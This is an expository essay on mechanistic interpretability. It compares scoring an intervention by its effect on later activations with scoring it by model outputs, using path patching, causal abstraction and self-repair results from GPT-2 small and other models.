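# Measuring an intervention's effect on later activations instead of model outputs

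## How an intervention's effect can be read inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output by studying the numbers it computes in between. Researchers call the numbers at a given point inside the network an activation. To find out what a part of the network does, they often intervene on it by setting its activation to a value it would not have had on the current input, then observe what changes. Most studies measure the effect at the network's output. For a language model, they measure how much the intervention changes the likelihood of one next word relative to another. But the network computes many other activations between the altered part and the output, and researchers can measure the effect on those instead.

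In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They found three components late in the network, which they called Name Mover Heads, that copy a name from earlier in the sentence and raise its score as the next word. They then altered four earlier components together and measured the effect inside the Name Mover Heads, which drew more on the first "John" and less on "Mary".

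This shows at least that the four earlier components influence where the three later ones take their information from. Wang and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the earlier components keep the model from copying the wrong name. That conclusion depends on the Name Mover label, which they had arrived at partly by measuring the model's output. So it is unclear whether the experiment gave them a new kind of evidence or still relied indirectly on output measurements.

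### The parts of a language model

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. A series of layers processes these lists in order; GPT-2 small has 12. Each layer adds its results to the running list and does not overwrite it, and researchers call the running list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

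$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list at the start, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what that layer's multilayer perceptron adds. The perceptron transforms each token's list separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can examine what any single component added to it. Later components take the sum as their input, so a change to an early component can affect all of them.

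Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current token with the keys at this token and earlier ones, turns the matches into attention weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. An earlier component can therefore change a head through its queries, keys or values. Researchers number heads by layer and position, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The Name Mover Heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The four heads that Wang and colleagues altered, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, shift the Name Mover Heads' attention weights by changing their queries at the last token of the sentence. In an ordinary run they lower the weight on the subject of the sentence, "John", so Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition Heads.

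At the end of the network, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The logit difference is the logit for one candidate minus the logit for another, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a given sentence means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

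Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead study features, which are directions in activation space that they treat as single units of meaning. To find features, they commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation $h$ from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. The standard training loss, $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$, does not include the model's output. Here $z$ lists how active each dictionary entry is, $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many entries.

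To build a probe, researchers choose a property in advance, such as a word's part of speech, label a set of inputs with it, and train a small classifier to recover the label from the model's activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that probes detect correlations. A successful probe shows that an activation contains the information, but not whether the model uses it.

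### Three runs, and two places to score them

The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. In the clean run, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the counterfactual run, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the patched run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence was about.

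The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching with activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model keeps track of the language, while patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was the subject and kept nearly everything else.

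An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which a component C switches on if either A or B does. Patching counterfactual activations into A alone, or into B alone, leaves C unchanged, although both matter. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the counterfactual one, reveals A and B here but misses them in a circuit where C needs both.

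A patched run can be scored by the change in the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference between the right and wrong answers over other scores. It is close to linear in the residual stream, so partial effects show up, and it ignores components that raise both answers equally. A known flaw is that a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

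An internal measurement scores the same run by the change in a later activation. Examples from Heimersheim and Nanda are a Name Mover Head's attention to the correct name, the activation of a key neuron or feature, and a probe's output. The altered component is called the sender, and the later component that the researcher measures is called the receiver.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a network of three equations, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$ and $Y = f_3(H_2)$, where $X$ is the input, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are hidden activations and $Y$ is the output. An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others alone. The input and the intervention together determine every later value. Suppose an intervention sets $H_1$ to a new value. Running the network with this change gives both $H_2$ and $Y$. An internal measurement compares $H_2$ with and without the change,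 and an output measurement compares $Y$.

The two measurements can still disagree. In this chain, $H_2$ can change without changing $Y$, but $Y$ cannot change unless $H_2$ does, because $f_3$ has no other input. Real experiments usually measure one head, not a whole layer, so the output can change through other paths while the receiver stays the same. Large networks also show self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that researchers have removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, other heads took over the copying, so the logit difference fell by only 5% despite a large change inside the network.

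"Interpretability in the Wild" measured effects mostly on outputs. It found the S-Inhibition Heads with path patching, which lets a sender's changed activation reach only chosen receivers, in this case the Name Mover Heads' queries. It ranked the candidate senders by how much patching them reduced the logit difference. It then compared the Name Mover Heads' attention before and after the patch, and the S-Inhibition Heads were named for the result of this internal measurement.

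One practical reason to prefer outputs is that they are easier to interpret. Each logit corresponds to a word, so a logit difference has a clear meaning. An attention weight is only partly interpretable, because it shows which token a head draws on but not what the head then does with the information. A change along a direction in the residual stream has no evident meaning until someone supplies a label such as "this head moves names".

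### Where behavior can enter

Whether internal measurements are independent of behavior depends on how broadly "behavior" is defined. Barez and colleagues define behavioral interpretability as the study of input–output pairs with the model as a black box, and mechanistic interpretability as the study of its internal computations. By that division, every patching experiment is mechanistic, even one in which the researcher records only the next word. For the dispute over internal measurement, behavior has to include the outputs a model produces while researchers alter its internals, as well as its outputs on ordinary inputs. Otherwise any intervention would count as independent of behavior by definition.

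Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the opposition between mechanistic and behavioral approaches "at best, misleading". They observe that researchers often infer a component's role by removing it, patching it or steering it (steering means adding to or scaling a direction during a run) and then looking at what the model does.

Behavior in the wide sense can enter an internal measurement when researchers choose which states to examine, when they label those states, and when they check the labels. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three closely corresponding steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions.

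Outputs often influence which internal states researchers choose to measure. Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backward. They kept the heads whose alteration moved the logit difference, then looked for heads that affected those, and so on toward the input. They therefore included every head because it affected one kind of output. Williams and colleagues add that the search for a mechanism typically starts from some behavior that calls for explanation, so outputs influence the choice before any patching begins. A sparse autoencoder extracts its dictionary from activations alone, but a researcher still has to pick a handful of features to study from what may be millions, and may well pick those that affect an output.

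Sharkey and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what makes a component active from descriptions of what happens downstream when it is active. The usual label for a feature describes what makes it active. People or language models look through the texts on which the feature is most active and name what those texts have in common. This method doesn't use the model's outputs, but it has other problems. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in a language model, depending on which collection of texts they saw.

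The Name Mover label is based on both output and internal measurements. Wang and colleagues first identified the heads by their effect on the logits, then found that they placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. They also used the heads' own matrices to calculate what each head would add to the stream if it attended perfectly to a given name, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This last test does not require the model to finish a sentence, but it does use the matrix that maps the stream to the output vocabulary.

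**Checking the labels.** Sharkey and colleagues put the test of a label as whether it makes good predictions about the network's behavior. Many standard scores have this form. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define how necessary a set of components $S$ is for a behavior as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[M(\text{output with } S \text{ replaced})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M(\text{ordinary output})\right]}$$

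where $M$ scores how well the model performs the behavior and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Some of their other scores need no output, such as the share of an activation's variance that a reconstruction fails to capture, but such a score tests the reconstruction and not the label.

Researchers can also test a component's label inside the network. Sharkey and colleagues note that a good description should predict what altering one component does to others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to also state in advance which downstream quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay roughly the same, because the same effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what the component does. An effect on the output may show that a component matters without showing what it does.

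A single study can use model outputs at one of these points and not at another. Wang and colleagues identified Duplicate Token Heads by an effect on the logit difference, which is an output measure. They based the label on the heads' attention, which went from the second "John" back to the first, and tested it on random strings of tokens, where the heads again attended to earlier copies of the current token. They called this a partial validation and listed further checks on the heads' matrices that they had not had time to run.

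### Three views of internal measurement

Williams and colleagues ask what determines the content of an internal state, and they name its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other internal states as candidates. Disagreements about internal measurement are largely about which of these relations researchers can rely on.

One view is that internal measurements give evidence independent of behavior. A change in a later activation is itself a fact about the computation, so it can count for or against a claim about the sending component even when the output stays the same.

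Another limitation of these measurements is that they still depend indirectly on model outputs. Researchers can learn about the sender from the receiver's response only if they already know what the receiver does, and they learned that from outputs.

The remaining view is that later states can get their meaning from sources other than outputs, such as the inputs that activate them, the network's weights or their relations to other states. Where researchers can show this for a particular receiver, they can learn about the sender from the receiver's response without relying on outputs.

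## Path patching and other measurements on later states

If patching one attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference, the head mattered, but the result doesn't show which later heads carried the effect. Path patching can separate these routes because it sends the changed activation only to the receivers the researcher chose. The researcher must still choose how to score the result, and the method's developers mostly scored it at the model's output.

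### The four runs of path patching

Wang and colleagues start with a test sentence, such as the one about Mary and John, and the same sentence with three unrelated names. They pick one head as the sender. The receivers are the queries, keys or values of chosen later heads or, to measure the sender's direct effect on the logits, the final state of the residual stream. They then run the network four times.

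1. In the counterfactual run, the network processes the sentence with unrelated names, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the clean run, the network processes the original sentence, and they save those activations too.
3. In the recording run, the network processes the original sentence again, but with the sender's output from the counterfactual run. The researchers freeze every other head, which means that they hold its output at the clean value whatever reaches its input. The multilayer perceptrons and rescaling steps recompute as usual. The researchers save the query, key or value that each receiver would have computed from this altered stream.
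4. In the scoring run, the network processes the original sentence once more. The sender gives its normal output and nothing is frozen, but the researchers insert the saved values at the receivers. Everything after the receivers recomputes, and the researchers read the logits.

Freezing the other heads blocks indirect effects. For example, head 7.3 could affect Name Mover Head 9.9 by changing head 8.6. Head 8.6 keeps its clean output in the recording run, so that effect doesn't reach the saved query. Similarly, Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 could influence 10.0, which is in a later layer, but the researchers record each receiver separately with the other heads frozen.

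"Direct" therefore means that no other attention head lies in between. A route from head 7.3 through the perceptron of layer 8 to head 9.9 still counts as direct, because path patching recomputes the perceptrons. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and left the perceptrons for later work. They had found that GPT-2 small could still do the task without any single perceptron other than the first, but not with all the later ones removed together. Perceptrons along the way may therefore account for part of what they call a head's direct effect.

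The result of a path patching experiment depends on which components the researcher freezes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this technique but freezes attention weights instead of whole head outputs. With the weights frozen, replacing an entire activation still produced 90% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in where heads attended. When only a learned direction within the activation was replaced, the part of the effect outside the intended path ran largely through attention weights at the position where the model produces its answer.

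After the recording run, researchers can measure the effect on the receiver by comparing its saved query with its query in the clean run. This doesn't require the scoring run. Wang and colleagues always did the scoring run, and measured a path's importance by how far the logit difference fell, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

### One intervention scored in two places

The S-Inhibition experiment shows how the two kinds of score work together. After finding the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues asked which earlier heads control them. They focused on the queries at the last token. They ruled out the values because the Name Mover Heads seemed to copy whatever token they attended to, and the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the words that make it the right answer.

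"Interpretability in the Wild" path-patched each earlier head into the Name Mover Heads' queries and identified the four S-Inhibition Heads by the drop in the logit difference. It looked at the Name Mover Heads' attention only afterward, when it patched all four heads together, and found that the attention shifted from "Mary" toward the first "John".

This selection would have missed a head that shifted the Name Mover Heads' attention without moving the logit difference. Wang and colleagues compared attention only for the four selected heads, so we can't tell from their experiment whether any such head exists. Automated versions of the method work in the same order. *APP* (2025) speeds up the search by first pruning the model for the task. It then starts path patching with the final logits as receivers and all attention heads as senders. Heads with a large enough effect become the next receivers,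 and the threshold gets stricter for senders further from the receiver.

A follow-up experiment by Wang and colleagues scored the same interventions both ways. They wanted to know what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on, and they suspected two signals. A token signal would identify the repeated name ("avoid John"), and a position signal would identify where that name first appeared ("avoid the second name"). They separated the signals by changing the counterfactual sentence. Using entirely different names in the same order keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal. Making Mary the giver inverts both. They patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from each kind of sentence into the original. This time they let all later heads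 recompute, because the heads that finally write the name also influence one another. The average logit differences were:

| Token signal | Position signal original | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six numbers are approximately $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

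The logit difference of −3.16 shows that the model now prefers "John" about as strongly as it used to prefer "Mary". The attention measurement agrees, and it also shows where in the network the preference flipped, which the logit difference does not. With both signals inverted, the Name Mover Heads attend to the first "John" and copy it. Wang and colleagues also report that the two signals account for the whole average gap between the Name Mover Heads' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

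### Giving every path its own input

Wang and colleagues tested one sender and one set of receivers at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to claims about any number of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

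The input $x$ appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy the parts of the network that several later parts use, until each path has its own copy of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies hold the same input, the result equals $G(x)$. The hypothesis that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$ concerns only the path through $x_3$. To test it, a researcher puts a counterfactual input into $x_3$, leaves the original in the other three copies, and checks whether the result changes.

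This reverses the logic of the S-Inhibition search. Wang and colleagues altered a path they suspected of mattering and looked for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues alter all the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and look for no effect. Their score for a hypothesis $H$ is the average unexplained effect:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c)}\Big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\Big]$$

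In this formula, $x_r$ is the original input, $x_c$ is the counterfactual, and $G_H$ is the copied network with $x_c$ on every unimportant path. The function $\delta$ measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance by the absolute difference between two numbers. A perfect hypothesis scores zero. The proportion explained, expressed as a percentage, is one minus the ratio of the score to the average effect of replacing the input on every path.

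Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction, a model's tendency to continue a sequence that it has already seen. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, the earlier "Nathan" makes GPT-2 much more confident that "athan" comes next. On the simplest account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it. An induction head in the second layer uses that record to find what followed the earlier "N", and copies it. They tested this account on two induction heads in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. The claim about the heads' values explained 64.1% of the effect on the model's loss (its error in predicting the actual next token), the claim about their queries 48.7% and the claim about their keys 53.3%. All three claims together explained 28.2%. Adding several kinds of path to the account raised this to 73.5%. Part of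 the gap arose because one of the heads also raised the probability of any token that had already appeared in the text, whether or not a sequence was repeating.

The claims in this experiment are about what a head's keys, queries and values depend on, but the score is the change in loss. If an omitted path altered a key without affecting the next-token prediction, the omission would not hurt the hypothesis's score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a related limit, using the example of identical components that determine an answer by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority has an unexplained effect of zero, whatever the other components do. They therefore advise reading the score as evidence that the chosen paths are sufficient, not that the list is complete.

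They used the method only to measure effects on outputs, but they note that it applies to arbitrary functions. For example, if $G$ ended at one head's query and $\delta$ measured the distance between two queries, the same formula would give an internal measurement.

### A worked example

A network with three equations shows how much can depend on where the researcher measures:

$$r = 2a, \qquad b = \max(0,\; 10 - r), \qquad y = r + b$$

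Here $a$ is the sender, $r$ is a later state that depends on it, and $b$ is a backup that supplies the difference when $r$ falls below 10, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over copying names. At $a = 5$ the network computes $r = 10$, $b = 0$ and the output $y = 10$. Patching $a$ to 0 gives $r = 0$, $b = 10$ and $y = 10$. The internal effect on $r$ is −10, and the output effect is 0.

Path patching splits this zero into two effects. The sender affects the output directly through $r$ and indirectly through the backup, which reads $r$. The table shows the result of sending the patched value along each route separately.

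| Route that carries $a = 0$ | $r$ as added to $y$ | $b$ | $y$ | Output effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the direct route | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Only the route through $b$ | 10 | 10 | 20 | +10 |

A researcher can therefore detect the sender's role from an output score by freezing the backup, but must either know about the backup or try freezing it without knowing its role. Freezing also puts the network in a state that it never reaches on its own. With nothing frozen, $y$ equals the larger of 10 and $2a$, so no input gives an output of 0. Measuring $r$ requires no freezing, and the patched run has $r = 0$ and $b = 10$, the same state the network reaches on its own when $a$ is 0.

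The average unexplained effect can mislead on the same pair of values. Under the hypothesis that no path matters, replacing 5 with 0 on both routes leaves $y$ at 10, so the unexplained effect is 0 and the hypothesis looks perfect. Under the hypothesis that only the direct route matters, 0 replaces 5 only on the route through $b$, which gives $y = 20$ and an unexplained effect of 10. A wider choice of inputs would expose the error. For example, replacing 8 with 0 on both routes lowers the output from 16 to 10, so the hypothesis that no path matters has an unexplained effect of 6.

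The internal measurement shows that $a$ controls $r$, but not whether this control affects the answer, and for values of $a$ from 0 to 5 it has no effect.

### Measurements that stop inside

Researchers can score an intervention using any of several internal quantities. In the formulas below, a prime marks the value in the altered run.

For an attention head, the simplest choice is the change in the weight that it places on each token $j$ from a given position $t$:

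$$\Delta A_{t,j} = A'_{t,j} - A_{t,j}$$

A head's attention weights add up to one, so any weight that leaves "Mary" goes to other tokens. Measuring these weights detects changes in the head's queries and keys but not in its values. When Wang and colleagues traced which heads feed the S-Inhibition Heads, they patched into the values, which changes what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on but not where they attend. To see such an effect inside the model, a researcher has to compare the head's output vectors.

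Features allow finer measurements. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For an active feature in one layer, they looked for its likely predecessor just before it, either in the previous layer's residual stream or in the output of the current layer's attention or perceptron. They then subtracted the predecessor's contribution from the activation and scored the later feature by

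$$1 - \frac{z'}{z}$$

where $z$ is the later feature's activation. A feature that falls from 8 to 2 scores 0.75, and one that switches off scores 1. Removing the closest match worked better than removing one picked at random from the five closest. A predecessor also mattered more when it was the only one active, which suggests that features with several active predecessors draw on more than one of them. The ratio has no value for a feature that was off to begin with, so it cannot record an intervention that switches something on. In the three-equation network it gives a score of 1 for $r$ and nothing at all for $b$, which goes from 0 to 10.

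A researcher can also remove one feature and record all the later ones. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer with 18 layers that reads the genes of a single cell as its tokens. Sparse autoencoders supplied the features. Kendiukhov took all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough, set each one in turn to zero and recorded the features at layers 6, 11 and 17. The score was Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread:

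$$d = \frac{\bar z' - \bar z}{s}$$

Kendiukhov counted a link between two features if $|d|$ was above 0.5 and the effect was consistent enough across the measurements. This gave 1,393,850 links, about 2.5% of the roughly 56 million possible pairs. Layer 6 received half of them and layer 17 fewer than a fifth, so the effect of removing a single feature faded with depth. The typical feature had 284 links, and the most connected one had 2,138.

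Because the method needs no labels, it can include features that Kendiukhov's previous study would have skipped. That study traced only 30 features, chosen because they matched known biology, but eight of the 20 most connected features in the full map had no biological annotation. The full map gives the number of later features that respond to each feature and the size of each response, but it does not show what an unannotated feature does. Some of the links may also be unimportant to the model, because dividing by the spread makes a tiny change in a very steady feature count as a large effect. Each feature's score is based on only 20 cells, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that small effects may have gone undetected.

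Kendiukhov also used later features to measure redundancy. For three related features $A$, $B$ and $C$, the ratio

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

compares the effect of removing all three at once with the sum of their separate effects. A ratio of 1 means that the effects simply add up. Across seven groups of features from the same biological pathway the average was 0.59, so the features' effects on layer 17 overlapped heavily. When Kendiukhov wanted to show that a feature pushes a cell toward maturity, however, the test went back to the output. It amplified features and compared the model's logits with the gene activity of mature and immature cells.

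Setting a feature to zero may put the network in a state it never produces by itself, and no choice of measurement removes this problem. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed how much the replacement value can matter. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number and letting only head 5.6 receive the noisy version cut this to 82.5%. When the head received a different number instead, the rate was 88.0%. The head seems to help the model recognize that a number is present, and swapping one number for another does not affect this.

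Probes offer another reading. If a probe scores an activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + c$, where $w$ and $c$ are the weights it learned in training, the intervention changes the score by

$$w \cdot (h' - h)$$

Only the part of the change that lies along $w$ affects the probe's reading. If a probe detects whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and patching a head flips the probe's reading, then the head influences that information at the probe's layer, but the network may not use it there. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe recovers information that does not affect what the network computes.

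The measurement with the fewest assumptions is the distance between the whole altered activation and the original, for example

$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

It needs no feature dictionary, probe or label. In a transformer it has a trap, though, because the residual stream keeps whatever enters it. If an intervention adds a vector $\Delta$ after layer $k$, then at a later layer $\ell$

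$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = \Delta + \sum_{j=k+1}^{\ell} \left(\text{change in what layer } j \text{ adds}\right)$$

The distance stays above zero even if no later component responds, because $\Delta$ is still in the stream. A researcher who wants to measure the network's response has to subtract $\Delta$ first. The distance also gives the same weight to a change that no later component reads as to one that many read.

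Researchers can also estimate links between features from the weights alone, without running the network. Laptev and colleagues describe one such method. An earlier feature $i$ writes along a direction $d_i$, and the dictionary for a later point detects feature $j$ along a direction $e_j$. When feature $i$ has activation $z_i$, it contributes

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$'s raw score. With $z_i = 4$ and $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.5$, the contribution is 2. Whether feature $j$ becomes active depends on the other contributions and on its threshold. If the threshold is 3 and everything else adds up to 0.5, it stays off. Laptev and colleagues use a simpler version themselves, and match features whose written directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ point most nearly the same way. A link of this kind is a prediction about the direct route between two features. It leaves out whatever happens along other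 routes, which is why they went on to test their matches by removing features. They also found active features with no active match in any of the places they searched.

### What causal abstraction requires of intermediate states

The measurements so far record whether a later state changed and by how much. A stricter test checks whether each state changes as predicted by a complete hypothesis about what the network computes. Causal abstraction takes this approach by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm whose variables people understand.

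Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced the method with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The researcher guesses that some location $L$ in the network holds $S$, runs the network on (1, 2, 3), and replaces the activation at $L$ with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). They call this an interchange intervention, which is the same as activation patching. If the guess is right, the network should now answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, they conclude that $L$ encodes $x + y$, so they draw a conclusion about an internal state by comparing only final answers.

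Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory, and its central condition is more demanding:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_{I})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

On the left, $\mathcal{M}_I$ is the network under an intervention $I$, $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the resulting values of all its variables, and $\tau$ translates those values into the algorithm's terms. On the right, $\omega(I)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $\mathcal{M}^*$. Since $\mathrm{Solve}$ covers every variable, the two sides have to agree on the intermediate variables as well as on the output, so checking the condition involves measuring internal variables. The theory also covers path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had under an earlier intervention. In path patching,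 this is the value saved in the recording run and inserted in the scoring run.

To compare intermediate variables, a researcher needs a way to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's values. Geiger and colleagues build this translation by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing each activation at the chosen location with the algorithm's value. In the addition example, the activation of $L$ on (4, 5, 6) stands for 9. If two inputs give the same activation but different values in the algorithm, no consistent translation exists and the proposed match fails.

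The score researchers usually report leaves most of this out. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. One of its examples is a tiny network that answers correctly on all four of its possible inputs but has an accuracy of only 81.25%. With two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of them. The score therefore reveals errors that ordinary testing would miss, but only by comparing outputs.

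*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same score for most of its tasks. One proposal is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "17 + 25" and replaces the activation thought to hold the carry with its value from "30 + 47", where nothing carries. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the best method at its best layer produced the predicted answer in 66% of swaps. The score involves no comparison of other internal states.

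Geiger and colleagues treat interchange intervention accuracy as a special case of a broader family of scores. Each score depends on a function, chosen by the researcher, that rates how similar two complete sets of values are. Interchange intervention accuracy uses a function that compares only the outputs, but the theory also allows functions that compare every variable.

The choice would matter for the three-equation network. Suppose someone proposes that, for values of $a$ from 0 to 5, the network computes $R = 2A$, keeps a second variable $B$ at 0 and always answers 10, and that the values of $r$ and $b$ are read directly as $R$ and $B$. When $r$ is swapped between any two inputs in that range, the network still answers 10, as the proposal predicts, so the accuracy is 100%. The full condition fails, because after a swap that sets $r$ to 0, the network has $b = 10$ where the proposal has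 $B = 0$. An output test can find the mistake only if the researcher also swaps $b$. Moving $b = 10$ from the run at $a = 0$ into the run at $a = 5$ gives an output of 20, where the proposal predicts 10.

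## The case that later states give evidence that outputs cannot

A logit adds up the contributions of the whole network in one number. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a word's logit into the amounts that the separate components add to it, as long as they hold the final rescaling step fixed. They call each amount the component's direct effect. If an intervention removes a sender and later components respond, the logit changes by

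$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{sender}} + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \Delta\mathrm{DE}_j + \Delta_{\text{rescaling}}$$

An output measurement gives only the total change in a logit. Large changes in what individual components add to the logit can cancel, and a component that adds nothing to it can change a great deal without appearing in the total.

People who think internal measurements give independent evidence argue that many different internal events can lead to the same output, so the output alone cannot show which of them happened. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to whole models. Two models may give identical answers, and so get the same benchmark score, even though one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

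### Making up for a missing component

The best-known evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where knocking out all three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. To find out why, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching with those heads knocked out. They gave the name Backup Name Mover Heads to the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the logit difference. In the undamaged network, four of the eight closely resemble Name Mover Heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

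Anyone who saw only the 5% would conclude that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the top-scoring word with the total change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers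 that depend on it.

Measuring each layer's direct effect on the logit showed which layers made up the difference. Removing attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 add more to the answer. Late MLP layers normally lower the top word's logit, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that raises it was missing. At the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation between the lost and restored logit was close to linear, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32.

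Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and measured the effect on ordinary text, including a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many late heads in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

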